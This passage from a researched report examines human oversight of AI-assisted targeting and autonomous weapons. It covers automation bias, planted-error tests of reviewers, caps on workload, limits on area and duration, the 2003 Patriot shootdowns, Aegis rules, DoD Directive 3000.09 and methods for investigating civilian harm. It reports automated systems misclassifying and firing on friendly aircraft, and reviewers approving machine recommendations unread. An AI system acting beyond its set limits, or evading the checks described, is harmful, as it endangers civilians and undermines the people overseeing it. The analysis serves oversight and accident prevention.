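These accounts are partly compatible. The military's statement describes what its rules require, while the unnamed officers described what they say happened early in the war. A 20-second check might also have been one stage of a longer process. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems, but finds that the evidence suggests a greater emphasis on speed than on accuracy. The 20-second figure is unverified and comes from one source, so it should not be treated as an average. The military could settle much of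 the dispute by publishing how long analysts spent on each case, which sources they opened and how often they rejected a suggestion, none of which is in its statement.

### Recording a human judgment first

One remedy is a blind review, in which the reviewer records an answer before seeing the machine's. If the two disagree, the case goes to another person. This resembles the second reading in the Dutch breast-cancer programme, with the software as the first reader.

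The new experiments support this remedy only indirectly. Participants in the West Point study always gave their own answer first and were reminded of it when they received the advice. Most kept their answer when the advice was wrong, but the study had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so it can't show how much the order helped. The pathology experts also judged each image alone first, but they did so two weeks earlier, and the AI's estimates still pulled them towards wrong answers. The drone study is also consistent with the remedy, but the different reliability rates weaken that evidence.

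Having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's recommendation is worthwhile, because supervisors can then see how often reviewers change their answers to match it. But if the queue contains only cases that the software has flagged as military, reviewers know the recommendation before they open a file. Supervisors can reduce this problem by mixing in cases that the software classified as civilian. These extra cases take time to review, but they give reviewers a chance to find real targets that the software missed.

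### Showing the evidence and the test history

After recording an answer, the reviewer should see the evidence beside the recommendation. For a building, the screen should show the latest image and the source and date of each report, with any evidence of civilian use displayed as prominently as evidence of military use. A summary alone is not enough, because it might present a ten-year-old report as current fact. The screen should also mark which conclusions came from software, so that the senior officers who receive them later know what they are approving.

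Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that designs work best when they lead people to check the machine's output independently, and that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A link to the original photograph is therefore usually more useful than a paragraph explaining the algorithm's confidence. The evidence can also be incomplete. At Minab, an outdated target record would have seemed to support the recommendation.

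Information about how well the software has performed in tests can influence reviewers considerably. In the West Point study, cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when told that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing" and 4.6 percent when told that it was still being tested. Among the public, the rates were almost identical, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent.

The cadets put more trust in advisers labelled as tested, although the advice in the experiment was right or wrong at random whatever the label. Kahn and colleagues see this response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would have been if the tested systems had given better advice. An impressive test record can increase automation bias in the same way if the tests took place in another country or before a major software update.

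A useful statement would therefore include specific test results, for example that testers tried the current version in March on 2,000 buildings in the same region, and that it labelled three in every 100 civilian buildings as military. If nobody has tested the software under the present conditions, the screen should show that instead of an older percentage.

### Planting errors to measure vigilance

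Supervisors can plant errors in reviewers' everyday work as well as in exercises, by adding recommendations that they know to be wrong. Airport X-ray systems already use a similar method, inserting pictures of imaginary weapons into images of real luggage. No public study appears to have tested it on targeting staff, but it could work like this:

1. A separate team prepares false recommendations, such as a bakery labelled as a weapons store, with enough evidence for a careful reviewer to notice the mistake. It also prepares some sound recommendations.
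2. The software mixes both kinds into the queue for planned targets.
3. Once the reviewer has decided, the software reveals the test, records the result and removes the case.
4. An interlock prevents any planted case from reaching the system that sends targets to aircraft or weapons, even if the reviewer approves it.

A test that plants false recommendations must also include sound ones, because otherwise a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything. Approving too many false recommendations is a sign of automation bias, and rejecting too many sound ones is a sign of algorithm aversion. Fatigue or poor training can also cause either result, so supervisors should talk to the reviewer before deciding on a remedy.

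Testing reviewers with only a few planted errors gives a very rough estimate of how often they catch mistakes. If a reviewer catches eight of ten, the true detection rate could plausibly be between about 49 and 94 percent. If a team catches 40 of 50, the range narrows to about 67 to 89 percent. Ten reviewers who each receive one planted error per shift would complete 50 tests in five shifts.

The results also help estimate how many real errors get through. If reviewers catch 80 percent of the planted errors and also catch 40 real ones, the queue probably contained about 50 real errors, of which about ten passed. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to notice as the real ones. If the planted errors are easier to notice, the estimate of missed errors will be too low.

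Reviewers might also dismiss a strange but genuine case as another test, or resent what feels like a trap. Supervisors should tell them about the tests and use the results first to improve the queue, not to punish individuals. The tests should not be run in live air defence, where a false missile track could distract a crew or cause a real launch. Crews can take the same tests in a simulator.

### A cap on cases per reviewer

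A cap limits how many recommendations one person may review in a shift. If a proper review takes 20 minutes and a reviewer spends eight hours of a ten-hour shift on reviews, the cap is 24. A system that produces 100 recommendations a day would then need five reviewers, or nine if two people had to review each recommendation separately.

Commanders can use the planted errors to set the cap, since targeting staff have no published limit to copy. If reviewers catch 85 percent of planted errors among their first 20 cases but only 60 percent after their fortieth, the cap should be well below 40, even if reviewers say they feel alert. Difficult cases should count more toward the cap than easy ones, because an apartment block may take ten times as long to check as an isolated radar.

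The cap works only if the queue stops when reviewers reach it. If the software keeps adding cases and the commander still expects the full list by morning, staff will shorten their reviews or pass the work to people without training. Reviewers can also get around a minimum review time by opening a file, waiting 20 minutes and approving it unread. A record of which evidence the reviewer opened would make unread approvals easier to detect.

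Stopping the queue will delay some justified attacks. The command can limit the harm by reviewing urgent threats first and leaving fixed buildings for later. It also has to stop rewarding approvals. Kahn and colleagues point out that staff may trust a system more than its accuracy warrants because they are following standing procedures. In that case, training the reviewer will not correct the problem, because the fault lies with the organisation rather than the reviewer's bias.

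A crew with 30 seconds to stop a missile can do very little to review a machine's recommendation. An operator who presses "approve" two seconds after the recommendation appears may still notice an obvious mistake, but has no time to check the evidence. Commanders should not count that approval as an independent safeguard when they decide what the weapon may attack.

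## Limits on what a weapon may do without approval

When a crew has no time to check a machine's recommendation, people can decide in advance what the machine may do. Under bounded autonomy, a machine may act without approval only within set limits of target type, place, time and number. The commander makes most of the judgments hours or days before an attack, when there is time to check a map and consider what else flies or drives there.

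Autonomous weapons have existed for decades. *Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) lists the Phalanx ship's gun, the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems, and Harpy-class loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) explains that the person who switches on an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The limits therefore have to be tight enough that anything the weapon is likely to attack within them is a lawful target.

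### What each limit prevents

Suppose an automatic gun protects a coastal radar station from attack drones. Its commander could set these limits.

| Limit | Error it prevents | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Target type: small uncrewed aircraft only | Firing at boats, vehicles or people | Firing at a friendly or civilian drone that looks the same |
| Area: within 3 km, over water | Hitting traffic at a nearby airfield | Hitting harmless objects that stray in |
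| Duration: two hours | Relying on an old check that the area is clear | Missing changes during those two hours |
| Number: four engagements | Letting one fault destroy dozens of objects | Up to four wrong shots, and any attackers after the fourth |
| Civilians: only while the bay is closed to boats | Hitting fishing crews with stray rounds or debris | Hitting people who never heard about the closure |
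| Supervision: an operator can stop the gun | Errors that the operator can see in time | Errors that happen too fast or don't show on the screen |
| Shutdown: at any limit, or if contact is lost | Attacks that nobody can stop any more | Harm from rounds already fired, and attackers that arrive later |

Area and duration matter more than they seem to. Suppose one harmless drone enters the 3-kilometre zone every two hours, and the software mistakes 2 percent of harmless drones for attackers. During a two-hour watch, the chance of a false engagement is about 2 percent. If the commander doubles the radius and leaves the gun on for 24 hours, the area is four times as large and the period 12 times as long, so about 48 harmless drones will enter. With the same software error rate, the chance of at least one false engagement rises to 62 percent.

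An area limit also requires the weapon to determine its own position. An enemy can jam or fake satellite navigation signals, so a mobile weapon that cannot confirm its position should behave as if it had left the permitted area.

The cap on engagements limits the damage from a fault that makes everything look hostile. It can also let real threats through. If an enemy sends ten drones, six will get past a gun that stops after four. The operator can reduce this risk by checking what the first shots hit and then authorising four more.

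The limit on civilian presence is the hardest to enforce, because a sensor usually can't see into a house, and planners may be wrong about who lives nearby. At Hawija, planners did not know about the displaced families. This limit works best at sea or in a closed military area, where people can keep checking that no civilians are present.

To shut down automatically, a gun only has to stop firing, but a loitering munition has to disarm itself and come down somewhere harmless. If loss of contact always triggers a shutdown, an enemy can disable the weapon by jamming its radio. A wired connection to an operator on site solves this for a gun beside a radar station. A drone 100 kilometres away cannot be wired, so its commander must choose between losing the mission and letting the drone continue unsupervised.

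### Approval before an attack, or a veto

A weapon that needs approval for each attack won't fire until a person agrees. If the person has only a veto, the weapon attacks unless told to stop. The operator may have the same information and deadline in both cases, but a distracted operator may let a missile through if the weapon needs approval, or let the weapon shoot down an airliner if there is only a veto.

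*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) points out that a person supervising a machine may not be able to intervene. The supervisor may not understand the system, may be unable to follow every step, or may be too slow. Automation bias can also make the supervisor reluctant to stop the machine.

A crew may have very little time to veto a launch. Suppose a ship's system needs six seconds to track and classify an incoming missile. Its interceptors fly at 1,000 metres per second and must hit the missile at least 5 kilometres from the ship. If the crew wants the option of a second shot, it needs two seconds to see whether the first interceptor missed. These figures are invented, and they ignore the time real interceptors take to accelerate. The table shows how long the ship can wait between the alert and the first launch.

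| Incoming missile | Longest wait with one interceptor | Longest wait that allows a second try |
|---|---|---|
| 250 m/s, detected at 25 km | 69 seconds | 60 seconds |
| 800 m/s, detected at 25 km | 14 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
| 1,500 m/s, detected at 50 km | 19 seconds | 1.5 seconds |

Against the slowest missile, the crew has time to ask whether the carrier has a jet there. Against the 800-metre-per-second missile, an operator who needs three seconds to notice the alert and press a button has 11 seconds left to think, or about one second per track if there are ten tracks. If the ship must leave time for a second attempt, the operator can't realistically stop the first launch. That interceptor flies for about 11 seconds, so the crew may still have time to destroy the interceptor in flight.

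A veto also works only if the system waits before firing. If it fires as soon as it has classified the track, the operator can stop only later shots. Designers should therefore build in a delay as long as the target's speed allows, and commanders should know how long the delay is.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. In one case a person approved the shot, and in the other the system fired automatically.

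On 23 March 2003 a battery near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. A British military inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence summarised in 2004, found several causes:

- **Misclassification.** The computer took the descending jet for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its criteria covered such missiles from all over the world and were much broader than the known Iraqi threat required.
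- **Missing IFF.** The Tornado did not answer the coded query, probably because its transponder had failed. The battery also had no codes loaded for a second, simpler query mode.
- **Weak links to other units.** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to rely on a neighbouring battery for contact with headquarters.
- **Limited training.** The crew had practised recognising generic threats but not spotting false alarms.

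The crew had about a minute to decide, which was enough time to question the computer's label. But they believed a missile was coming straight at them, and they had little other information. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot took it for an enemy radar and fired a missile at the battery, according to the AI Incident Database. A reporter with the unit said its computer was creating false targets. Nobody died, but the incident shows that a false label can endanger the battery as well as the aircraft.

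On 2 April, a battery mistook a US Navy jet flown by Lieutenant Nathan White for a ballistic missile and shot it down. The battery's launchers had been on standby, so the automatic mode could not fire until the crew received an order to make them ready. That order amounted to approving an attack, although the people who gave it and carried it out may have thought of it as a precaution.

According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board concluded in its summary that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their operators should have had a larger part in choosing targets. The board also blamed poor identification equipment and the failure to combine Patriot radar data with data from other sensors. MIT Technology Review adds that the board thought the Army had deployed too many Patriots because of flawed intelligence.

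The identification problem had already appeared in exercises. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board as "puzzled as to why this deficiency never garners enough resolve and support" for a proper repair. The operators had also lost some of the skills they needed to catch the errors. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), they had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had become worse at keeping track of everything else in the air.

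Tighter target criteria might have saved the Tornado, because Iraq was not known to have most of the missiles the computer was looking for. But a limit on target type fails when the computer mistakes an aircraft for a permitted target, so tighter criteria would have done less for White, whose jet had been classified as the kind of target the battery was there to shoot down.

### What the Army changed

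In December 2004 the Army announced software changes to help Patriot classify and match tracks in crowded airspace. It also said it was giving battalions satellite radios to reach the headquarters responsible for identification. Government Executive had reported that the Army was speeding up work on Blue Force Tracking, which shows where friendly forces are. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, which would require new displays and training as well as new software.

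These changes match the causes well, but there is no public measurement of how much they reduced the risk. Militaries have since used Patriot in other wars, mostly with far fewer friendly aircraft overhead than in 2003, so the small number of reported friendly shootdowns is weak evidence that the software improved. Training is also easier to neglect than equipment, because operators' skills fade without any visible fault.

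### How Aegis crews set automatic modes

The Navy's Aegis has much the same automatic functions as Patriot, but its crews use them differently. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the two systems using unclassified documents.

| Function | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying tracks | Separate rules for sending IFF queries, labelling tracks and removing false ones | One automatic identification mode |
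| Proposing an attack | "Auto SM" alerts the crew to a threat, and a person fires | Semi-automatic mode ranks threats, and a person fires |
| Firing | "Auto-Special" fires at threats that meet set conditions unless a person stops it | Automatic mode does the same |

Aegis crews write these conditions in advance as rules, which the Navy calls doctrine statements, and can turn them on separately or together. A hypothetical rule might cover only objects flying low and fast towards the ship from one direction. The crew could activate it after an intelligence warning of a missile attack and cancel it before the ship reaches an airline route. Aegis ships also have a fire-inhibit switch, operated with a physical key, that blocks launches whatever the software recommends.

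Separate rules let a crew automate a tedious job, such as sending IFF queries, without giving the system permission to fire. But they also make new mistakes possible. A rule that removes false tracks might remove a real missile, and a rule written for one location may cover an airport once the crew has moved. Each rule should have an expiry time and a map of the area it covers, and the new watch should check both at every handover.

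CSET attributes the main difference between Patriot and Aegis to the two services' habits. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and training relied on rote drills. On Aegis ships, several qualified sailors help identify a track even when the system could do it alone. CSET also notes that Patriot crews in some of the 2003 incidents were using the semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the wrong target.

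Relying on people did not prevent the Vincennes shootdown or the Gettysburg's attack on two American jets. In the Vincennes case, Aegis had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing. A 1991 Navy training manual, quoted by CSET, warned that IFF equipment might be faulty, but it also told crews to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply arrived. Under that rule, a broken transponder could make a friendly pilot a target even though a person was making the decision.

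### The American rules

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but "any tank of this model" does not.

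The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. It also does not ban any particular weapon, as an official stressed to Breaking Defense (2023). A weapon must complete its attacks within a period and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator before continuing. The directive sets no maximum period, area or number of attacks, and leaves those limits to the people who design and use each weapon.

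Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before forces receive them. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

The main exemption covers weapons that operators supervise while defending bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. These weapons may select only equipment ("materiel") as targets. Patriot and Aegis broadly fit this description, so a similar new system would still need testing and a legal review but could skip the senior review, even though such systems have killed friendly aircrew and airline passengers. The exemption is understandable because ships need these defences, but limiting targets to equipment does not protect people inside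 an aircraft that the weapon misclassifies as a missile.

The definition of supervision also requires only that an operator be able to stop the weapon "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which does not guarantee that anyone can stop the first wrong shot. The 2012 version of the directive barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle from choosing new targets if it lost communications. The 2023 version drops that provision and lists degraded communications among the failures designers must guard against.

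Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the Pentagon follows its own policy. Officials would not tell reporters which weapons had gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, and ten officials cannot represent more than 300 AI projects. Still, without monitoring, nobody may notice that a weapon has begun to operate in conditions its designers never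 tested.

### The pending revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised text appears to have been made public by early December. The 2023 version is therefore the latest available, although the Pentagon may have changed its internal rules.

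Senator Ruben Gallego warned the defense secretary in June that a hurried revision could endanger American and allied troops, especially if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his letter's warning about friendly fire and civilian harm. An annual review could also improve safety, since software now changes much faster than it did in 2012. The result depends on whether reviewers use evidence from tests and accidents to tighten limits as well as relax them.

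CSIS, a Washington research institute, wants the revised policy to treat the whole chain of software from detection to attack as a weapon system. This would address a gap in the directive, which does not apply to systems that are not weapons. If one program recommends a target, another chooses the missile and a person approves the result in seconds, each part may satisfy the rules while the whole process runs almost automatically. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* instead recommends tightening the existing terms, which people often confuse.

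A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always "in the loop" for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. But the targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 anticipates systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor them, according to NDTV. Both can be true if the official was describing current practice, but under the doctrine people would eventually veto the AI's actions instead of approving them in advance.

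### The Red Cross proposals and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict and those that target people directly. For all other autonomous weapons, it has recommended limits since 2021 that closely resemble the ones in the coastal example. These limits cover the type of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the presence of civilians. They also require people to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off in time.

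Unlike the American directive, these proposals would rule out some weapons no matter how carefully a commander used them. The ban on targeting people has a practical basis, because whether someone may be attacked often depends on their conduct. A fighter who is surrendering or badly wounded is protected, and a civilian such as a farmer may carry a rifle. Software would have to judge intent from a few movements, and trained soldiers often get that judgment wrong.

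Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. In September 2026, the treaty's expert group adopted a final report by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the group's text.

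The treaty's Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. It gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The conference works by consensus, so one country can block a decision.

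The UN's disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement", while the ICRC called it a missed opportunity. The result is a small step forward, since the group's task is now to draft an instrument, which could still be binding. But the conference left the hardest question to the same consensus process. States that want a treaty could negotiate elsewhere, as they did for landmines in the 1990s, although the countries with the most advanced weapons might not join.

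Existing law applies to autonomous weapons, including the duties to distinguish civilians from fighters and to take feasible precautions, but governments have not agreed on how much human control those duties require. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists some of the competing terms. Britain's military requires "appropriate human oversight", NATO refers to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and 42 states called in 2025 for "meaningful human control", but none of these phrases specifies how long an operator must have to veto an attack.

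### The case for wider autonomy

The most convincing argument for wider autonomy is speed. A crew that must approve every shot may lose its ship to a fast missile, and the new American targeting doctrine suggests that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. The argument is strong for defending against incoming missiles but much weaker for attacking a parked truck or a building, where the commander usually chooses the deadline.

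Lost communications are a harder problem. If a drone must always return home when it loses contact, an enemy can easily defend against it by jamming the link. A partial answer is to have a person choose the particular target before contact is lost, so the drone only has to follow and hit it. This preserves much of the military benefit, but once contact is lost, nobody can call off the attack if a child walks up to the target. The time between the person's last look at the target and the impact therefore needs a strict limit.

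Supporters also argue that machines are more consistent than people. Software does not get tired or frightened, and it would not have reported the Vincennes airliner as descending. Consistency is a good reason to let software measure altitude or block a launch at a friendly aircraft. It is a weaker reason to let software decide to kill, because the Patriot batteries also applied their classification rules consistently, and those rules were wrong for the conditions in Iraq.

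### The case for strict limits

Wood and Rebera argue that people using software whose reasoning they cannot inspect may be unable to set limits against its mistakes, because they don't know which mistakes are possible. This is true of limits that depend on the software's recognition, such as limits on target type. But limits on area, duration and number of attacks reduce the harm from any mistake, including one that nobody has imagined, so they should be strictest when a system is new.

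Wood and Rebera would rely heavily on the trained judgment of the people who decide whether to use such a system. Experienced officers may well notice a danger that no rule covers. However, people develop good judgment by seeing the results of their decisions, and a commander may have little experience of how a new weapon fails. Commanders should use their judgment to decide whether to use the weapon within its limits, not as a substitute for those limits.

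Critics also worry that nobody will be responsible for a machine's mistake. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, answers that people who use autonomous weapons are like dog handlers, who remain responsible for an animal whose behaviour they can't fully predict. The comparison makes it clear who is responsible when one officer chooses the weapon, the area and the time, but less clear when a company updates the software, a headquarters sets the limits and a tired operator turns the weapon on. A handler also knows one dog for years, while an update can change a weapon's behaviour overnight. Forces should record who set each limit and which software version the weapon was running.

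Copies of the same software can also repeat an error on a large scale. Suppose 500 crews each have an independent 2 percent chance of mistaking a new type of ambulance for a military truck. On average, ten crews will make the mistake. If 500 weapons run identical software that has a 2 percent chance of containing this fault, the average is also ten, but there is a 98 percent chance that none of them make the mistake and a 2 percent chance that all 500 do. Engineers can repair all the copies at once, which is an advantage over retraining 500 crews, but only if someone notices the first error and can stop the other weapons.

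A force can prepare for this by capping automatic attacks across the whole fleet as well as for each weapon. After the first few automatic attacks on a new type of object, every weapon would need approval to attack that type again until analysts had checked the results. An air-defence battery could keep its automatic mode for objects whose speed and path no crewed aircraft could match, provided two separate sensors agreed on the measurements. Anything that might have people aboard would need a person's approval, even though waiting would sometimes let a missile through.

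## Investigating errors and learning from them

A cap on automatic attacks gives analysts time to check the first results, but the pause helps only if they can recognise a mistake. An armed force that misses most of its errors cannot tell whether its safeguards work. Suppose a force makes 100 false engagements in a year and finds ten of them. The next year it introduces a checklist that cuts false engagements to 50, and starts interviewing survivors, which raises the share it finds to 30 percent. It now finds 15 errors instead of ten, so it could wrongly conclude that the checklist had failed.

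### How false engagements go uncounted

US military crews and analysts are fairly good at noticing when a strike kills someone in the open or in a car, but they often miss a family under a collapsed roof. McNerney and colleagues use this difference to explain an odd result in the Joint Staff's 2018 review. Military sources helped identify all but 23 of 191 confirmed incidents in the war against the Islamic State, yet reports from outsiders, such as relatives and aid groups, accounted for 58 percent of the casualties the Pentagon identified from 2015 to 2017. The military's sources were weakest on strikes on buildings, which tend to kill many more people at once.

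Officers may not realise how much civilian harm they miss. In *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations*, Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues (2024) recall that all the officers from that campaign who spoke to the 2018 reviewers insisted they always knew when an operation had harmed civilians.

That confidence makes it easy to dismiss outside reports. In March 2017, American forces struck a school in the Raqqa area of Syria that they believed held 30 Islamic State fighters. The military rejected the first reports of civilian deaths because it had no photograph or video confirming them. Human Rights Watch and a United Nations commission then interviewed local people, including victims' relatives, and found that civilians had been living in the school and only a few had survived. The military changed its finding, classifying the reports of civilian deaths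 as "credible".

McNerney and colleagues found that when assessors reviewed reports of deaths from strikes on buildings, they often demanded positive proof from military sources instead of applying the official "more likely than not" standard. But video that shows no bodies is weak evidence that nobody died indoors. Suppose that 70 percent of these reports are true, and that video misses the dead in 90 percent of the strikes that killed people inside, which is close to the rate in Afghanistan, where it missed them in 19 of 21 cases. A video without bodies then lowers the chance that a report is true only from 70 to 68 percent. That still meets the standard, so the military should accept the report.

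A force can also find the bodies but wrongly count civilians as combatants. Lewis and colleagues describe how staff declared that an area had no civilian use and then treated everyone there as a combatant. Someone might object if a woman appeared on the screen, but staff assumed that any man was a fighter. If they keep that assumption after the strike, they will record a dead farmer as a fighter and the attack as a success. In 2012 the New York Times reported that the Obama administration counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later showed otherwise. The Director of National Intelligence denied in 2016 that officials treated all such men this way.

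Near misses leave even less of a record. A crew that aims at a bus by mistake and recognises it as a bus five seconds before firing has made nearly the same error as a crew that fires, but no casualty assessment starts because nobody is hurt.

### Official and independent counts

McNerney and colleagues compare official and outside estimates of civilian deaths in American operations in 2019. The outside figures come from Airwars, a British monitoring group, and the UN mission in Afghanistan. The last row of the table uses figures that the Director of National Intelligence published in 2016 for 473 strikes outside active war zones.

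| Operations | Official estimate of deaths | Outside estimate | How outsiders counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syria, 2019 | 21 | 490 to 1,118 | Local news and social media |
| Afghanistan, 2019 | 108 | 559 | Interviews with victims, witnesses and medical staff |
| Strikes outside active war zones, 2009–2015 | 64 to 116 | 200 to just over 900 | Mostly press reports, with some interviews |

Neither the military nor outside groups have all the evidence. The military knows where its bombs fell but rarely visits the site. Outside groups hear from families but cannot see the strike logs, so they may blame the wrong air force. They may also count one person twice because a name was spelled two ways, or accept an armed group's claim that its dead fighters were civilians. The Airwars figures cover the whole American-led coalition, so allies may have caused some of the deaths.

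These problems probably can't explain the gap in Syria, where even the lowest outside estimate is 23 times the official count. The fivefold gap in Afghanistan is smaller but more persuasive, because UN staff there could question witnesses in person. The official count is much closer to a minimum than to a best estimate, though the truth doesn't necessarily lie halfway between the official and outside figures.

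### How to investigate an error

A sound investigation could follow these steps:

1. Preserve the video, radar recordings, chat messages and strike logs, along with the software version and a copy of the target database as it was that day.
2. Build a timeline of what each screen showed, what each person heard and what each person did.
3. Separate individual mistakes from the conditions that made them likely.
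4. Compare the case with earlier ones.
5. Give each fix an owner, a deadline and a budget.
6. Test the fix under the conditions that caused the error.
7. Send the results to everyone involved and to other units that could make the same mistake.

The first step, collecting and preserving the records, can be difficult. McNerney and colleagues found that staff sometimes typed strike logs by hand, and that some of the people assessing casualties in Iraq and Syria could not access the network that held the official combat assessments. After the military replaced the program that stored strike video, one official had to fly to another country to get a copy of the old database. Investigators also need to copy the target database before anyone corrects it, because the correction would hide what the planners saw.

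Reconstructing strikes can take many people. After one intense series of strikes in Iraq, a team of ten worked only on putting three days of coalition strikes in order so that investigators could replay them. This was necessary because advisers in the field, the strike cell and headquarters had all used different map displays.

For the third step, investigators can show the same recordings to other trained crews who don't know how the case ended. If eight crews in ten make the same mistake, replacing the original operator will achieve little. If only one does, the original operator's training or fatigue is worth examining.

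Investigators often skip the fourth step. According to McNerney and colleagues, the inquiry into the bombing of the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz did not consider earlier strikes, and so failed to recognise that many of the bombing's causes were long-standing problems. In Afghanistan between 2009 and 2012, analysts regularly reviewed many investigations together, and commanders changed their guidance in response. Both the number and the rate of civilian casualties fell. Other changes in the war may have contributed, and Lewis again co-wrote the studies that report the fall. Still, in the later campaign against the Islamic State, the coalition tracked civilian harm but did not analyse its causes, and the rate rose year after year.

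Fixes tend not to be made when nobody is responsible for them. For example, nobody in particular has to act on a recommendation to "improve information sharing". It is much harder to ignore an instruction for the air operations centre to send the no-strike list to gunships by 1 March. Lewis and colleagues report that four years of work by a Joint Chiefs group on civilian casualties led to a single lessons paper in 2013, and that the Pentagon did not carry out the paper's recommendations.

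Testing a fix shows whether it works and whether it has created a new problem. Outsiders still cannot tell whether the Navy's repairs after the Gettysburg shootdown work.

### Layered barriers

The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Lewis and colleagues found that this model fitted their collection of more than 2,000 cases of civilian harm. The four kinds of hole they describe are poor communication, poor knowledge of civilian life, false assumptions and a failure to consider less harmful options.

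Three days before the Kunduz attack, Médecins Sans Frontières sent the hospital's coordinates to American and Afghan forces. Headquarters had them on its no-strike list, but the military did not usually share that list over aircraft data links. The coordinates from the ground controller led the gunship's crew to an open field. They then found a building about 400 metres away that matched the description "T-shaped", and the controller cleared them to attack it. A working safeguard at any of these points might have saved the hospital.

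The Swiss cheese model is easy to teach and useful for sorting large numbers of cases. However, it can make a series of checks look safer than it is, because a shared fault, such as a wrong database entry, can cause all the checks to fail at once.

### Control-loop analysis

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a method that focuses on the connections between safeguards and treats safety as a matter of control. A controller, which may be a person or a program, gives instructions, receives feedback about the results and acts on a picture of the situation that may be wrong. For each controller, the analyst asks which instruction was missing, mistaken or badly timed, what picture the controller had, and what feedback should have corrected it. The analyst then asks the same about whoever supervised that controller. Leveson and colleagues used the method to study the 1994 shootdown of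 two US Army helicopters by American fighters over northern Iraq, which killed 26 people.

In an invented case, an aid agency's drone carries medicine to an island every morning, and an airspace office sends a list of approved flights to a coastal gun battery. One day the drone leaves two hours late. The office updates the list, but the new version does not reach the battery. The operator sees a drone that is not due and asks headquarters whether any civilian flight is expected. The duty officer checks the same outdated list and says no, so the operator fires.

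| Controller | What the controller believed | Missing feedback | Possible fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun operator | No civilian drone was due | The screen did not show the list's age | Show the age, and mark an old list "unknown" |
| Duty officer | The list was a separate check | Nothing showed that the battery had the same list | Telephone the airspace office |
| Airspace office | The battery had the new list | The battery sent no receipt | Require an automatic receipt, and call if none arrives |
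| Battery's commander | The arrangement worked | Nobody reported earlier late lists | Record every late list and review them monthly |

An investigator using a simple barrier analysis might count two failed checks and recommend that a third person look at the list. The table shows that a third person would have seen the same old list. It also points to the commander, who believed the arrangement was safe because it had never hurt anyone. Perhaps the list had arrived late a dozen times before, when no drone was in the way. To test the fixes, the commander could hold back an update during an exercise and check whether the screen changes to "unknown" and the office calls.

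Control-loop analysis takes longer, and an analyst can keep tracing causes up the hierarchy until responsibility is so widely shared that nobody acts. No published comparison appears to show which method prevents more false engagements. It seems sensible to sort most cases by barriers and keep control-loop analysis for serious accidents and for errors that recur after a fix.

### The missing review of the Minab strike

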